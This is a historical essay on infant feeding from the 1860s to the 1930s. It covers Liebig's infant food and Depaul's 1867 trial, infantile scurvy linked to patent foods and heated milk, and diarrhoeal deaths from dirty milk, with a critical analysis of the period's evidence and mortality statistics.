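Corrections in research papers were slow to reach the people who gave advice. In 1889 W. B. Cheadle of the Great Ormond Street children's hospital in London was still using a protein figure of about 3.5 percent, and he specified nutrients to a thousandth of a percent. He learned of the problem from Rotch's work and had a colleague redo the analysis for his 1892 edition, but the new figure of 2.35 percent was still too high. In 1910 the makers of Mellin's Food, a malted product based on Liebig's, printed a manual for mothers that gave 3.42 percent, almost exactly Simon's figure from 1838.

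### The trial in Paris

In 1867, the Paris obstetrician Jean-Anne-Henri Depaul tested Liebig's food on four newborns whose mothers could not breastfeed them. According to Kean, they weighed between 5 and 9 pounds, and Liebig himself prepared the first batches. Depaul began with twins, who died within two days. The other two developed green diarrhoea and also died within days. Depaul then stopped and reported the deaths to the French Academy of Medicine. *They Perished in the Cause of Science* (Lieffers, 2024) traces the origins of the food and the quarrel that followed the test.

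It isn't clear that these infants needed a new food. A year earlier, Depaul's *On the Management of Weak New-Born Infants* described his care of feeble babies in a hospital that employed wet nurses. He had the nurses check every day that the baby was swallowing milk. If the same nurses were available in 1867, the alternative to Liebig's food was breast milk, the safest food for a newborn not fed by its mother.

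Liebig's German supporters objected that Depaul had given the food too strong, since newborns need it diluted, and that the infants had been close to death when he started. But the recipe of 1865 contained one ounce of water to five of milk and described the strained soup as ready for use, with no instruction to dilute it for the youngest infants. If undiluted soup was dangerous to newborns, so was the published recipe. And if Liebig did make the first batches, he could have adjusted them.

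The second objection is more serious, and the surviving details do not settle it. A 9-pound newborn is large, so the four were probably not all feeble from birth. But birth weight is a poor guide to whether a baby is ill. That the twins died so quickly also supports Liebig. Newborns usually get very little milk in their first two days, and most survive, so a food with the wrong proportions would not normally kill a healthy one that fast. Either the twins were already very weak or something acute went wrong, such as a failure to swallow or digest the food at all.

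At the Academy the pharmacist Guibourt made other criticisms. He said the food was difficult to prepare, and he thought that cow's milk with a little sugar and a fifth of its weight of water was closer to human milk than Liebig's mixture. The comparison was useful because most hand-fed infants would otherwise have had cow's milk. But the argument soon became one about nations, three years before France and Germany went to war. Liebig, who had earlier insulted the complexions of Frenchwomen, wrote to the Academy that "thousands of infants of the Teutonic race" were healthy on his food. A member replied that the Latin race "condemns and rejects it". An English newspaper also accused Depaul of "scientific infanticide".

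Lieffers attributes the controversy to several concerns, including the food's impracticality, disputes among chemists, the risk Depaul took with the infants and Liebig's celebrity. Liebig does not seem to have considered that his theory might be wrong. He quoted with approval a writer called Hecker, who reasoned that newborns must be able to digest the food because it contained the same ingredients as mother's milk.

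### What four deaths can show

The deaths are evidence against the food only to the extent that the infants would have lived without it. If half of such infants died anyway, and each death was independent of the others, the chance that all four would die is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. If 80 percent died anyway, the chance is 41 percent, and four deaths would not be surprising.

Both rates have some basis in the records of the time. Bauzon's *Du sevrage*, a Paris thesis of 1877 that Depaul examined, cites a mortality of nearly 50 percent for artificial feeding. The higher rate is about what the Abbé Gaillard had found at his worst foundling hospice. Tarnier and Chantreuil's *Physiologie et hygiène de la première enfance* (1882) gives a lower rate, with deaths in the first year often above 30 percent.

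The calculation needs two corrections, in opposite directions. Twins share a birth, a mother and often a low weight, so their deaths are not independent. If the twins would have lived or died together, Depaul effectively had three cases.

| Infants who would have died anyway | Chance that all four die | Chance if the twins count as one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 6% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 41% | 51% |

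The rates of 50 and 80 percent also need correcting for time, because they cover a whole year, while Depaul's infants died within days. Bauzon notes that deaths were most frequent in the first eight days of life, but only a fraction of the year's deaths fell in any one week. For ordinary hand-fed newborns, the first row of the table is therefore probably closer to the truth than the second, and four quick deaths would be very hard to explain by chance. For infants who were already dying, the last row may be too low.

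The interpretation of the trial therefore depends on how ill the four infants were at the start, which the two sides disputed. A larger trial would have made this matter less. Four deaths among four infants are compatible, at the usual 95 percent standard, with any underlying death rate above 47 percent. Depaul could not have distinguished a food that killed every newborn from one that was no worse than the feeding bottles already in use.

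He had good reason to stop. A doctor who sees four infants die in a row on a new food should not give it to a fifth, whatever the statistics. But the four deaths were too little evidence to settle the argument at the Academy.

### A better trial with the means of 1867

A fair test needed a second group of infants. Depaul could have given Liebig's food and diluted cow's milk to alternate infants who had no prospect of a nurse, which would have spread the feeble ones over both groups. He would have needed to fix the strength of the food in advance, preferably with Liebig's agreement, and to keep counting deaths for months. If half the infants fed cow's milk died within a year, but only 30 percent of those fed Liebig's food, a little over 90 infants in each group would have given a good chance of detecting the difference. A test of that size was feasible, since Gaillard's comparison of two provincial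 hospices in the 1840s or before had covered 397 children.

Starting with older infants would also have been sensible, because there were already doubts about starch. In 1867 a Toronto doctor named Cumming, who was promoting his own artificial milk, called starch "utterly unfit for the stomachs of young infants" in *Food for Babes*. Autopsies later supported his view. Tarnier and Chantreuil report that a doctor named Guillot found a powder coating the inflamed intestines of infants raised on starchy foods. Iodine turned the powder blue, the standard sign of starch. Another doctor found that the stomach of a newborn fed only on milk flour was full of the flour and stretched almost to bursting. Malt was supposed to prevent this, and a few drops of iodine on a baby's stool would have shown whether it had.

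Weighing infants could reveal a problem with their food sooner than counting deaths. Depaul already knew that a baby who seems to suck may still fail to gain weight. By 1882 Tarnier and Chantreuil had published a table of daily growth by type of milk. In their first month, infants gained an average of 25 grams a day on cow's milk and 36 grams on human milk. A doctor with a few dozen infants could have detected a difference that large within weeks.

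In 1869 a German scientist carried out something close to a proper comparison, which Kean describes as thorough and controlled. In it, infants did worse on Liebig's food than on their mothers' milk, a wet nurse's milk or plain cow's milk, and the food was especially bad for those under two months. This was four years after Liebig began to promote the food, and the method had already been available in 1865.

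Later makers sometimes collected better evidence than Liebig had. The German doctor Philipp Biedert tried his cream mixtures on 74 sick infants who could not tolerate cow's milk and followed them through their first year. Only five died, but he had no comparison group. When Tarnier tried the same mixtures at the Paris Maternité hospital, infants generally tolerated them better than cow's milk, pure or diluted, but much less well than human milk or ass's milk.

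### Why the food kept selling

The scandal did little damage outside France. In November 1867 an American journal published Liebig's recipe under *Miscellaneous Items*. It described the food as an imitation of human milk "as close as chemistry can make" and did not mention the deaths in Paris. The journal's version used skimmed milk, which removed most of the fat. By 1869 the food was on sale in Europe and the United States. Sales had benefited from a rumour that Prince Albert Victor, a grandson of Queen Victoria, was eating it.

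Manufacturers mainly tried to make the food easier to prepare. *The Value of Extract of Malt and Loefland's Concentrated Liebig's Food*, a promotional article from 1878, says that mothers would spare no expense or fatigue for their babies but found the soup too much trouble. The manufacturer Loefland solved this with a ready-made concentrate. Liebig visited his works in the spring of 1866, a year before Depaul's trial, and approved the product, the theory and the apparatus. In London, Savory and Moore sold a mixture that needed only milk and water, and Mellin sold an extract that needed no cooking.

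Many infants did well on these foods, or at least appeared to. A *Monthly Summary* of the period guessed that of any six infants, one would refuse Liebig's food, one would take it without benefit and four would thrive. It considered this a good result, which may have been fair given how many hand-fed infants died. But the estimate was based on impressions, and the *Summary* also objected that the food was too sweet and had no fat of its own. Liebig's food and Mellin's were both mixed with cow's milk, so the milk may have been the reason some babies did well. Tarnier and Chantreuil, who knew the soup and its commercial extracts, thought well-made pap was better.

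Babies fed patent foods also looked healthy. The London doctor Eric Pritchard wrote scornfully that they grew "visibly and ponderably fatter", to the delight of their parents. A large, placid baby was the best advertisement for a food, and any later illness was easy to blame on something else, especially scurvy, which takes months to appear.

Doctors were in a poor position to warn parents, because several had endorsed the products. *On the Hand-feeding of Infants* called Mellin's version of Liebig's food "as perfect a substitute for mother's milk as can be procured". Baker and colleagues describe how Henri Nestlé posted brochures to new mothers. He also enlisted a professor named Lebert to promote his milk food. In *Infant Feeding and Infant Foods* (1882), a speaker at the Medical Society of the State of New York admitted that he had lent his name to Nestlé's food about fifteen years earlier.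 When he tried it on children, most of those aged a few months or more tolerated it fairly well. He changed his mind when a new advertisement advised against the old preparation and recommended a modified one, and he now called most of Lebert's claims untrue. In the same year, another medical journal printed *Nestle's Milk Food*, a short notice that recommended the product and referred readers to its advertisement.

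Parents could hardly judge such claims, and chemical analysis came late. *Infants' Food* (1891) reports that Nestlé's product was about a third sugar and 39 percent other carbohydrate, while Neave's, a rival, had only traces of sugar and 69 percent other carbohydrate. It said that they could not both be right, and that a food matching human milk was "still to be found". In 1910 Mellin's manual, the one with Simon's old protein figure, still promised a food that "entirely fulfils" the conditions for feeding an infant from birth.

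American paediatricians responded with a product of their own. Rotch argued that doctors, not "non-medical capitalists", should set the rules for infant feeding, and under his percentage method doctors prescribed the contents of each bottle. In 1891 he set up the Walker-Gordon Laboratory in Boston, which made up these prescriptions and delivered the milk to homes daily. By 1907 there were Walker-Gordon laboratories in twenty North American cities. The milk was cleaner than most and the protein target was now about right, but Rotch specified ingredients to a hundredth of a percent, a precision that most hospital laboratories could not achieve, let alone kitchens. Diluting cow's milk also did not change the kind of protein in it. Cow's milk protein is mostly casein, which forms a tough curd, and human milk protein is not, so a bottle with exactly the prescribed percentage could still be indigestible.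 Doctors then altered the prescription and tried again. In 1909, when the method had been in use for almost twenty years, the Edinburgh paediatrician J. S. Fowler observed that it "seems to proceed on experimental lines".

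## Scurvy in infants fed patent foods and heated milk, 1870s–1910s

By the 1890s chemists had nearly correct figures for the protein, fat and sugar in human milk. A food could match all three but lack vitamin C, and an infant fed on it could become seriously ill after six months or more. Humans cannot make vitamin C, and without it the body cannot maintain its connective tissue, so small blood vessels leak and growing bones weaken. This disease, scurvy, had killed sailors for centuries. In the last quarter of the nineteenth century doctors began to recognise it in infants, many of them from prosperous homes.

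### Months of apparent health

The most striking sign was pain. An affected baby screamed when anyone moved its legs and otherwise held them so still that they seemed paralysed. The cause was bleeding under the periosteum, the membrane that covers the bones. Spongy, bleeding gums, the telltale sign of scurvy in sailors, were a poor guide in infants. Lomax explains in *Difficulties in Diagnosing Infantile Scurvy before 1878* (1986) that they are not obvious until a child has several teeth.

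Scurvy took months to appear because infants are born with some vitamin C and use it up gradually. In *Infantile Scurvy* (1914), the New York paediatrician Alfred Hess and his colleague Mildred Fish thought that an infant fed only heated cow's milk starts to lose the protective substance in the first days of life. Yet most of the American infants with scurvy in an 1898 survey were between 7 and 14 months old, according to Rajakumar's history of the disease, also titled *Infantile Scurvy* (2001).

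The food could supply plenty of energy and protein, so some infants grew well until they fell ill. Hess's book *Scurvy, Past and Present* (1920) includes the weight chart of a baby who developed scurvy while gaining normally. Rogers's *A Case of Infantile Scurvy* (1903) describes a nine-month-old in Bristol who had lived since birth on sterilised milk and a famous patent food. The child had been fretful for only a few days when it began to cry out at any touch and bled into one eye socket. Other infants were never quite well. Snow's *Infantile Scurvy* (1895) describes a baby in Buffalo who had taken a dried milk food since the age of one month and had always been delicate, but whose mother did not notice tender limbs until eleven months. Regular weighing could have shown within weeks that a food was badly proportioned, but it was an unreliable test for a missing vitamin.

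### Cheadle and Barlow

In 1878 W. B. Cheadle, the London doctor who was still using the wrong protein figure in 1889, described three children aged between 16 months and three years who had scurvy as well as rickets, a softening of the bones. Rickets was the most common disease at his hospital and scurvy was extremely rare, so he looked for what other children with rickets had that these three lacked. Poor children usually ate potato mashed with gravy. These three had been given no potatoes or fresh milk, and they recovered when Cheadle gave them potatoes, fresh milk and raw meat.

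Other doctors had seen the disease but had not identified it as scurvy. In 1875 Thomas Smith, at the same hospital, considered scurvy in one infant but rejected it because the gums were normal. German doctors called the disease "acute rickets". Thomas Barlow, who had performed the autopsy on Smith's patient, collected 31 cases in 1883, 11 of them his own. He showed that the painful legs had blood under the periosteum, as in adult scurvy, and that infants recovered on raw-meat juice, fresh milk and orange juice. Scurvy was therefore the essential disease, though rickets often accompanied it. Barlow also warned parents not to rely on patent foods alone for long.

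Infantile scurvy existed before patent foods. Descriptions of "acute rickets" that look like scurvy date from the 1850s, before Liebig's food, and one of them concerns mainly artificially fed babies. But Barlow thought the disease had recently become more common, because he doubted that the leading children's doctors of the previous generation could have overlooked it. By 1894 he had seen 33 typical cases, 27 of them in prosperous families. A consultant's patients tend to be rich, but scurvy was also rare among the poor children at his hospital. So poverty, which confounds many comparisons of infant feeding, cannot explain the disease.

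American doctors recognised infantile scurvy later. William Northrup told the New York Academy of Medicine in 1894 that he had first seen the disease in 1889, twenty years after Liebig's food went on sale in the United States. The patient was a foundling whose scurvy he recognised only at the autopsy. Many doctors continued to miss it. Jacobson (1910), in *Infantile Scurvy Involving the Hip Joint*, reports that John Lovett Morse of Boston saw 30 cases as a consultant and found that the family doctor had recognised only five. In the other cases, the doctors had diagnosed rheumatism, teething, infantile paralysis, syphilis or arsenic poisoning.

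### The survey of 1898

In 1897 the American Pediatric Society appointed a committee to collect every case of infantile scurvy it could find in North America. The committee sent notices to the medical journals and letters to county medical societies, professors of children's diseases and anyone who had published a case. Doctors who replied received a printed questionnaire about the infant's age, home, earlier illnesses, symptoms, treatment and full feeding history. When an answer about diet was unclear, the committee wrote again. After almost a year it had 379 cases from 138 observers.

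The replies specified the diet in 356 cases. The committee counted infants more than once if they were fed more than one food, so the rows below overlap.

| Food when scurvy developed, or shortly before | Cases |
|---|---|
| Any proprietary food | 214 |
| Mellin's Food | 83 |
| Malted milk | 48 |
| Sterilised milk | 107 |
| Condensed milk (except with Mellin's Food) | 38 |
| Pasteurised milk | 20 |
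| Breast milk, alone or with other food | 12 |
| Raw cow's milk, alone or with other food | 5 |

Proprietary foods appear in 60 percent of the cases, but this figure alone cannot show that they caused scurvy. It has to be compared with the percentage of healthy infants who ate them. If 30 percent of healthy infants of the same age and class did, the odds of having eaten such a food would be 60 to 40 among the sick infants and 30 to 70 among the healthy ones. The odds ratio would be 3.5, a strong association. If 60 percent of healthy infants ate them, there would be no association. The committee had no figure for healthy infants, but it could have got one by asking each doctor to fill in just one more form, describing the diet of the next healthy baby he saw of the same age.

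Doctors' expectations may also have distorted the table. Northrup and others had already blamed patent foods, so a doctor was more likely to think of scurvy when a baby with sore legs was fed one. The table also cannot always show whether a food or the milk mixed with it was responsible. Of the 83 infants on Mellin's Food, 22 were fed it with condensed milk and 16 with sterilised milk.

The figure for breast milk is more informative, even without a comparison group. Only 12 of the 356 infants were getting any breast milk. If just a quarter of comparable infants were still getting some, and it gave no protection, the number should have been about 89. The low number agrees with Cheadle's statement, quoted in *Scurvy In Children*, that he had never seen the disease in an infant at the breast.

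The recoveries are better evidence than the diets, because each infant's condition can be compared before and after treatment. Scurvy had usually persisted until the diet changed, and then it cleared up so quickly that it astonished the committee. Many infants had taken drugs without benefit before they were correctly diagnosed. Eleven recovered when their doctors added fruit juice, beef juice or both to an unchanged diet, and 58 recovered on a new diet without fruit juice. But 257 got a new diet and fruit juice together, so it is unclear which of the two worked. A few reports were puzzling, such as that of an infant who recovered after moving from breast milk to sterilised milk. Some of these babies may not have had scurvy.

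One case from the society's discussion isolated the effect of heating better than most of those in the survey. A five-month-old had lived since birth on milk from the Walker-Gordon laboratory, sterilised for forty minutes. Joseph Winters changed only the heating, ordering the same milk heated to just 150°F (66°C) for ten minutes, and the baby recovered.

The committee cautiously concluded that scurvy followed long use of a diet unsuited to the child, and that the risk seemed to grow the more a food differed from the natural one. Augustus Caillé dissented because he thought scurvy was a chronic poisoning by toxins from the gut and that heating milk was not in itself responsible. Edward Buckingham of Boston said that either sterilised milk caused scurvy or collective investigations were an unreliable way to get information, and that he was willing to believe both. The society adopted the majority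 report by 18 votes to 1.

### The cost of heating milk

Doctors heated milk because bacteria in it killed far more infants than scurvy did. In 1892 Shaw quoted a count of 1,943 infant deaths from diarrhoeal disease, 97 percent of them among artificially fed infants. He advised parents to heat a mixture of milk, cream, sugar and water to at least 212°F (100°C) for twenty minutes or more, and to give nothing else until the tenth month. Shaw knew of evidence that boiling made milk less nutritious, but he considered sterility more important and believed that his mixture copied mother's milk "in every essential particular". The mixture was chemically a good copy, but infants fed nothing else for ten months could develop scurvy.

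Of the 379 infants in the American survey, 29 died, and the committee doubted that scurvy itself had killed more than a few. Judged by deaths alone, heating milk was therefore a sensible choice. The society's members disagreed about when to heat it and how much. William Booker of Baltimore did not believe that sterilising milk caused scurvy, but he recommended it only from June to October, when milk spoiled fastest. This rule would have protected many infants from scurvy anyway, because they would have returned to raw milk before using up their vitamin C. Rowland Freeman of New York preferred to heat milk all year, but no more than necessary. He said that even well-run dairies rarely bottled milk with fewer than 5,000 bacteria per cubic centimetre, and that there might be millions by the time an infant drank it. He recommended 155°F (68°C) for thirty minutes. Most of the colleagues he polled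 also preferred pasteurisation to sterilisation, and eight mentioned scurvy as a possible disadvantage of sterilising.

Gentler heating did not prevent scurvy. In 1901 a large Berlin dairy began to pasteurise all its milk at about 60°C (140°F), and parents boiled the milk again at home, as was the German custom. Hess (1917) reports in *Infantile Scurvy* that three Berlin doctors saw 32 cases of scurvy between 1896 and 1900, about six a year, and 83 in 1901 and 1902, more than forty a year. The dairy stopped pasteurising, and the number of cases fell as suddenly as it had risen. Growing awareness of the disease could explain the rise in diagnoses but is unlikely to explain the fall.

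The best evidence on the other side came from Paris, where Gaston Variot distributed sterilised milk from a dispensary in the Belleville district and weighed and inspected more than 800 infants week by week. According to a congress report of 1900, also titled *The Artificial Feeding of Infants*, he had found no scurvy in four years, although marked anaemia was fairly common. Hess objected that these infants were a fair test only if they had eaten nothing else for at least six months. He also suspected that the anaemia was sometimes mild scurvy. Variot's milk came in small, airtight bottles, which may also have helped preserve its vitamin C, because the vitamin breaks down when it reacts with oxygen.

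### Hess and orange juice

In 1912 several infants developed scurvy at the Hebrew Infant Asylum in New York, where Hess worked. The asylum was pasteurising their milk at 165°F (74°C) for twenty minutes and giving them no orange juice. Hess and Fish called the lack of juice an oversight. Rajakumar says the asylum left it out because the New York Milk Commission believed that milk heated to 145°F (63°C) kept its chemical constituents. This explanation may apply to the later cases, which occurred after the asylum switched to milk pasteurised at that temperature.

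Hess and Fish then treated infants by changing one item of their diet at a time. They gave one baby raw milk in place of pasteurised, in the same quantity and mixture, and the signs of scurvy began to fade within a week and disappeared within two. An ounce of orange juice a day worked much faster, even after boiling. Juice from grated orange peel also worked, and it left the fruit for older children. Diluting the milk with water containing a tablespoon of mashed potato per pint cured scurvy too, but commercial potato flour did not. Some of the sick infants had been getting 120 calories per kilogram of body weight, so they weren't short of energy. Hess and Fish recommended giving orange juice or potato from the first weeks of life.

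Hess then compared different milks in small groups of infants, evidently without giving them orange juice, although he already knew it would protect them. He gave it once signs of scurvy appeared. None of six infants on freshly pasteurised milk developed scurvy, compared with four of sixteen whose milk had stood for one or two days after pasteurising. Hess concluded that staleness mattered as well as heat. The numbers are too small to establish this, since four cases spread at random among the 22 infants would all fall in the larger group about a quarter of the time. But the idea fits the chemistry, because milk that stands has more time to react with oxygen.

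The worst food he tried was Keller's malt soup, a mixture of malt, flour, milk, water and potassium carbonate. After five or six months on it most infants had definite scurvy, especially if the milk was pasteurised. Liebig's food had the same ingredients, except that it used a weaker alkali, potassium bicarbonate. Liebig added the bicarbonate to make his food more like human milk, but it may have reduced the food's vitamin C, which breaks down faster in alkaline mixtures.

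Even in 1917 Hess doubted that a missing substance was the whole explanation. Very different foods could produce scurvy, yet only some of the infants fed any one of them fell ill, and he thought a toxin from the intestine might be the immediate cause. In hindsight, differences in how much vitamin C the infants had stored at birth and got from their food could explain much of why only some fell ill. Orange juice worked whichever theory was right, and doctors were using it to prevent scurvy well before chemists isolated vitamin C around 1930.

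### Could anyone have found the fault earlier?

Chemists of the 1880s could not have discovered the lack of vitamin C by analysing the food. Human milk contains about 5 milligrams of the vitamin per 100 grams, and the protein figures that Mepham collected differ from one another by up to several hundred times that amount. More accurate scales would not have helped either, because nobody knew there was anything else to look for. There was also no animal test yet. Most animals make their own vitamin C and cannot get scurvy. Between 1907 and 1912, the Norwegians Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich showed that guinea pigs on a diet of grain develop scurvy and that fresh vegetables or fruit prevent it.

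By the middle of the nineteenth century, however, doctors knew that citrus fruit was effective against scurvy. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind had given six different remedies to six pairs of sailors with scurvy, and the pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered within days. An 1858 English textbook on children's diseases recommended oranges, lemons and potatoes for scurvy. It was also common knowledge that sailors got scurvy after months on preserved food, and an infant living on dried food and water had much the same diet. Cheadle made this connection in 1878, and a manufacturer could have made it ten years earlier.

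To confirm the suspicion, someone had to follow infants for most of a year. If one infant in twenty on a food developed scurvy, a group of 60 would have had a 95 percent chance of including at least one case. If the rate was one in a hundred, the group would have needed about 300. Both sizes were feasible, since Variot followed more than 800 infants. The doctors would also have had to recognise scurvy, and many did not. But they could have tested any baby with unexplained leg pain by giving it fresh food, which often brought improvement within days, according to *Annotations*, a summary of Barlow's teaching. Such a study could still mislead, as Variot's result shows. If the infants also ate potatoes at home, a food that was unsafe as a sole diet would have appeared safe.

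A foundling hospital could have run the study, because it chose what its infants ate and kept some of them long enough. A manufacturer could have paid for one. Neither had to, and no government required such evidence before a food went on sale. The American Pediatric Society funded its own survey and could only publish the results. A food that did badly in a study could still have been sold with a printed instruction to add orange juice or potato, which would have prevented most of the harm.

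## Dirty milk and the arrival of controls, 1850s–1930s

A great many infants died of diarrhoea, and few of scurvy. *Infant Feeding and Infant Foods*, a talk given in New York in 1882, attributed 40 to 53 percent of infant deaths to diseases of the digestive organs. Patent foods gave little protection, because parents mixed them at home with whatever milk or water they had.

### From the cow to the bottle

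Milk could pick up bacteria at every stage between the cow and the child. In 1858 a Lancet article quoted by Mepham put mortality among young children in London, Manchester, Leeds and Birmingham at between 40 and 55 percent, double the rate in country districts. It partly blamed "the unwholesome diluted milk of unhealthy badly-fed cows". In New York, some dairies kept their cows in crowded sheds beside distilleries and fed them the hot mash left over from making spirits. Sick cows could also pass diseases such as tuberculosis to children through their milk.

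Country milk often went hours without cooling on its way to the city, which gave bacteria time to multiply. *Estimating the Effects of Milk Inspections on Infant and Child Mortality, 1880-1910* (Anderson, Charles and colleagues, 2021) describes how American dealers of the mid-nineteenth century regularly skimmed off the cream or added water. Both practices made the milk less nutritious, and dirty water added bacteria. When New York prosecuted one dealer for selling skimmed milk, a well-known chemist testified that the man was a public benefactor, because the paediatrician Abraham Jacobi had warned against too much butterfat in children's milk.

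Milk that arrived clean could still spoil at home. According to Reid, William Howarth, Derby's medical officer of health, suspected that privy middens (toilets over a pit) contaminated the milk in nearby houses. The child-minders who fed the babies of Lancashire mill-workers often took in several at once, and when they went out they left a girl under 13 in charge.

The bottle itself was a further source of infection. Many nineteenth-century bottles had a long rubber tube between the milk and the teat, which let a baby feed lying down with nobody holding the bottle. Nobody could scrub the inside of the tube, so old milk collected there. Fortescue-Brickdale (1904), in *Lac Vinum Infantum*, noted that poor families in Bristol often boiled their infants' milk, but he pictured them then pouring it into a dirty bottle with "a long and septic tube". Anyone could have found this fault by cutting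 open a used tube. Yet in 1858 a ladies' association in Brighton was giving feeding bottles to poor mothers to save infants, and France did not ban the sale of bottles with tubes until 1910.

### Summer diarrhoea

Severe diarrhoea can kill a baby within days through loss of water and salts, and deaths from it surged every summer. Woodbury's *Causal Factors in Infant Mortality* (US Children's Bureau, 1925) found that deaths from stomach and bowel diseases in eight American cities between 1911 and 1916 were 13 times as common in August as in January. Infants born in June had the highest death rate. They reached their third month in August, and bottle-fed infants were most likely to die of these diseases at that age.

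Doctors disagreed about which microbe was responsible. *Infantile Mortality* (1906) reports that many investigators blamed a bacillus like the one that causes tropical dysentery, but that nobody had proved it. Nearly all the victims were artificially fed, and the article suggests that this was because bottle-fed infants swallowed more of the microbes, had less resistance to them than breast-fed infants, or both. Both explanations have held up, since warm weather speeds the growth of bacteria in milk and human milk contains antibodies that cow's milk cannot replace.

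In Derby between 1900 and 1903, diarrhoeal diseases killed 58 of every 1,000 hand-fed infants and 10 of every 1,000 breast-fed ones, according to Howarth's figures, reprinted by Divine. Arthur Newsholme, a public health doctor in Brighton, had begun to suspect bottle-feeding around 1895, when inquiries at the homes of infants who had died of diarrhoea showed that most had been bottle-fed. Unlike the American committee on scurvy, he later collected figures for other infants too, through a house-to-house census that began in 1903 (Morabia, Rubenstein and Victora, 2013).

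An appendix from National Academies Press reports that among 1,259 surviving infants, 62 percent were breast-fed and 22 percent bottle-fed. Among 121 who died of epidemic diarrhoea, 6.5 percent were breast-fed and 80 percent bottle-fed. Newsholme calculated that infants fed fresh cow's milk were 48 times as likely to die of diarrhoea as breast-fed infants, and those fed condensed milk 94 times as likely. These ratios are imprecise, since only about eight of the infants who died were breast-fed, but they are far too large for poverty or frailty alone to explain.

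### Condensed milk

Infants did worse on tinned milk than on fresh milk, even though tinned milk left the factory with fewer bacteria. Manufacturers made condensed milk to keep well in households, and had not tested it as an infant's only food. Poor mothers bought it because it was cheap and needed no ice. The skimmed kind had almost no fat, which supplies about half the energy in human milk, and the usual sweetened kind contained a lot of added sugar. Mothers also had to dilute it, often with dirty water, and an opened tin might stand in a warm kitchen for days.

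A British inquiry in 1894 eventually led to condensed skimmed milk being labelled unfit for infants. Unlike a missing vitamin, the missing fat was something the makers had removed themselves and any competent chemist could measure, so they could have printed the warning on the first tin. But a warning did little for a mother who could not afford anything better. A few years after the inquiry, women inspectors in Derby recorded what hand-fed infants were eating, and Howarth concluded that sweetened condensed milk was perhaps the worst food of all, followed by bread and rusks.

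Newsholme's figures probably exaggerate how much worse condensed milk was than fresh milk. The families who relied on condensed milk were among the poorest, and their infants would have had more infections whatever they were fed.

### Milk depots

French doctors were the first to organise a supply of safer milk. *The "Goutte De Lait"* (1904) traces the movement to Nancy, where in 1890 Professor Hergott founded a charity that paid poor mothers to breastfeed. Over ten years it gave about 2,000 mothers an average of ten shillings each. In 1892 Pierre Budin opened a clinic at the Charité hospital in Paris that supplied sterilised milk to mothers who could not nurse. Gaston Variot followed a few months later in Belleville, and then Dr Dufour of Fécamp opened a depot he called the *Goutte de Lait*, or "drop of milk".

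Dufour's depot supplied each feed ready mixed in its own small bottle. *Sterile Milk for Infant Feeding in France* (1903) describes a similar depot in Versailles. Farmers milked the cows at 5:30 a.m., and the milk arrived an hour later. A maid divided it into bottles with water, sugar and a little salt, then heated them to 102°C for 45 minutes. The mother collected a day's feeds in a basket and only had to warm each bottle. Poor families paid 20 centimes a day and wealthy ones a franc. Staff weighed the infants every week, and if one lost weight, a doctor changed its diet.

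Supporters reported excellent results. In 1900 none of the 422 infants at one Paris station died of gastro-enteritis. But that station dropped any mother who broke its rules, so its figures may have left out the infants of careless mothers. Across Paris, infant deaths from gastro-enteritis fell by about a quarter, from 3,274 in 1896 to 2,461 in 1900, but 1896 was an unusually bad year. Deaths over the whole of 1896–1900 were only 11 percent lower than in the previous five years.

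British depots were mostly municipal. Liverpool's supplied more than 6,000 infants in three years, at 1s. 6d. a week each, and lost about £6,300 over four years including the start-up costs. Women inspectors visited the mothers at home, since families sometimes misused the milk. Fortescue-Brickdale compared infants fed by the depots with all infants in the same towns:

| Town | Period | Deaths per 1,000, all infants | Deaths per 1,000, depot infants |
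|---|---|---|---|
| Liverpool | 1901–1903 | 167.3 | 78 |
| Battersea | July–December 1902 | 143 | 98.9 |
| St Helens | 1899–1902 | 172.2 | 98.2 |

These comparisons favour the depots because an infant had to survive long enough to reach one, and many infants die in their first days. Excluding deaths in the first week of life lowers Battersea's borough rate from 143 to 118.9 and removes more than half of the depot's advantage. The depot's medical officer also left out 14 infants who had died after less than a week on the milk, which reduced the depot's rate to 63.4. This exclusion is harder to justify, because bad milk can kill a baby in less than a week.

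Other biases made the depots look less effective than they were. Many of their infants were already seriously ill when they started on the milk, and the figures for whole towns include breast-fed infants and the children of the well-off. The depots probably helped the infants who used them, but the table can't show by how much.

The depots are less likely to have lowered the death rate of whole cities. Liverpool's infant mortality fell from 188 per 1,000 in the late 1890s to 151 in 1903, but G. F. McCleary, who reported on the Battersea depot, pointed out that depots fed too few infants to produce falls of this size, and that the weather, epidemics and sanitation had also changed. Of nine French towns with depots, only three had clearly favourable results. In New York, the department-store owner Nathan Straus had funded depots supplying pasteurised milk since 1893. Local doctors praised them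 almost unanimously, but the evidence had the same weakness.

### Cleaner dairies, inspection and pasteurisation

Another approach was to keep milk clean from the start. Stuttgart had the first dairy supervised by doctors, and one in Frankfurt opened in 1877 with 30 cows and had 81 by 1881. Its owner let three doctors, a vet and a chemist oversee it. The cows ate only dry food, and workers washed the stables and bottled and corked the milk on site. In the United States, milk produced this way became known as certified milk after the Newark doctor Henry Coit organised a medical commission in 1893 to set standards for a dairy and inspect it. Certified milk was clean but expensive, so it did little for the families whose infants were dying.

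City inspection covered everyone's milk, but early inspectors mostly tested for added water and missing cream. Milk could pass both tests while carrying millions of bacteria. Cities only later added limits on bacteria and tested cows for tuberculosis.

Heating the whole milk supply was the most direct remedy. Chicago made pasteurisation compulsory in 1908, with some exceptions, and New York and other large American cities followed over the next few years. Cities had hesitated partly because doctors feared that heated milk would cause scurvy. Heating also did not keep milk safe for long. Robertson and Mair, whom Fortescue-Brickdale cites, showed that if milk is boiled for half an hour and then left warm, dangerous bacteria soon grow in it. Pasteurised milk therefore still needed ice during delivery and at home. Manufactured ice appeared in the late nineteenth century, but electric refrigerators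 became common in American homes only in the 1930s and 1940s.

### How dangerous was the bottle?

The Children's Bureau's investigators collected birth records from eight cities, including Johnstown, Pennsylvania, and Baltimore, and identified which infants had died in their first year. They then visited the mothers and asked how they had fed the child each month. The study covered 22,967 live births and 2,555 deaths. It left out illegitimate infants and families who had moved away, because they were hard to trace.

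The share of infants who had no breast milk rose from 10 percent in the first month of life to 42 percent in the twelfth, so Woodbury calculated a separate death rate for each month. The table gives some of these rates, in deaths per 1,000 infants alive at the start of the month.

| Month of life | Breast milk only | Breast milk and other food | No breast milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16.9 | 36.4 | 54.7 |
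| Third | 3.7 | 12.9 | 21.2 |
| Sixth | 2.1 | 5.9 | 17.7 |
| Ninth | 3.2 | 2.9 | 10.7 |
| Twelfth | 4.4 | 2.7 | 6.4 |

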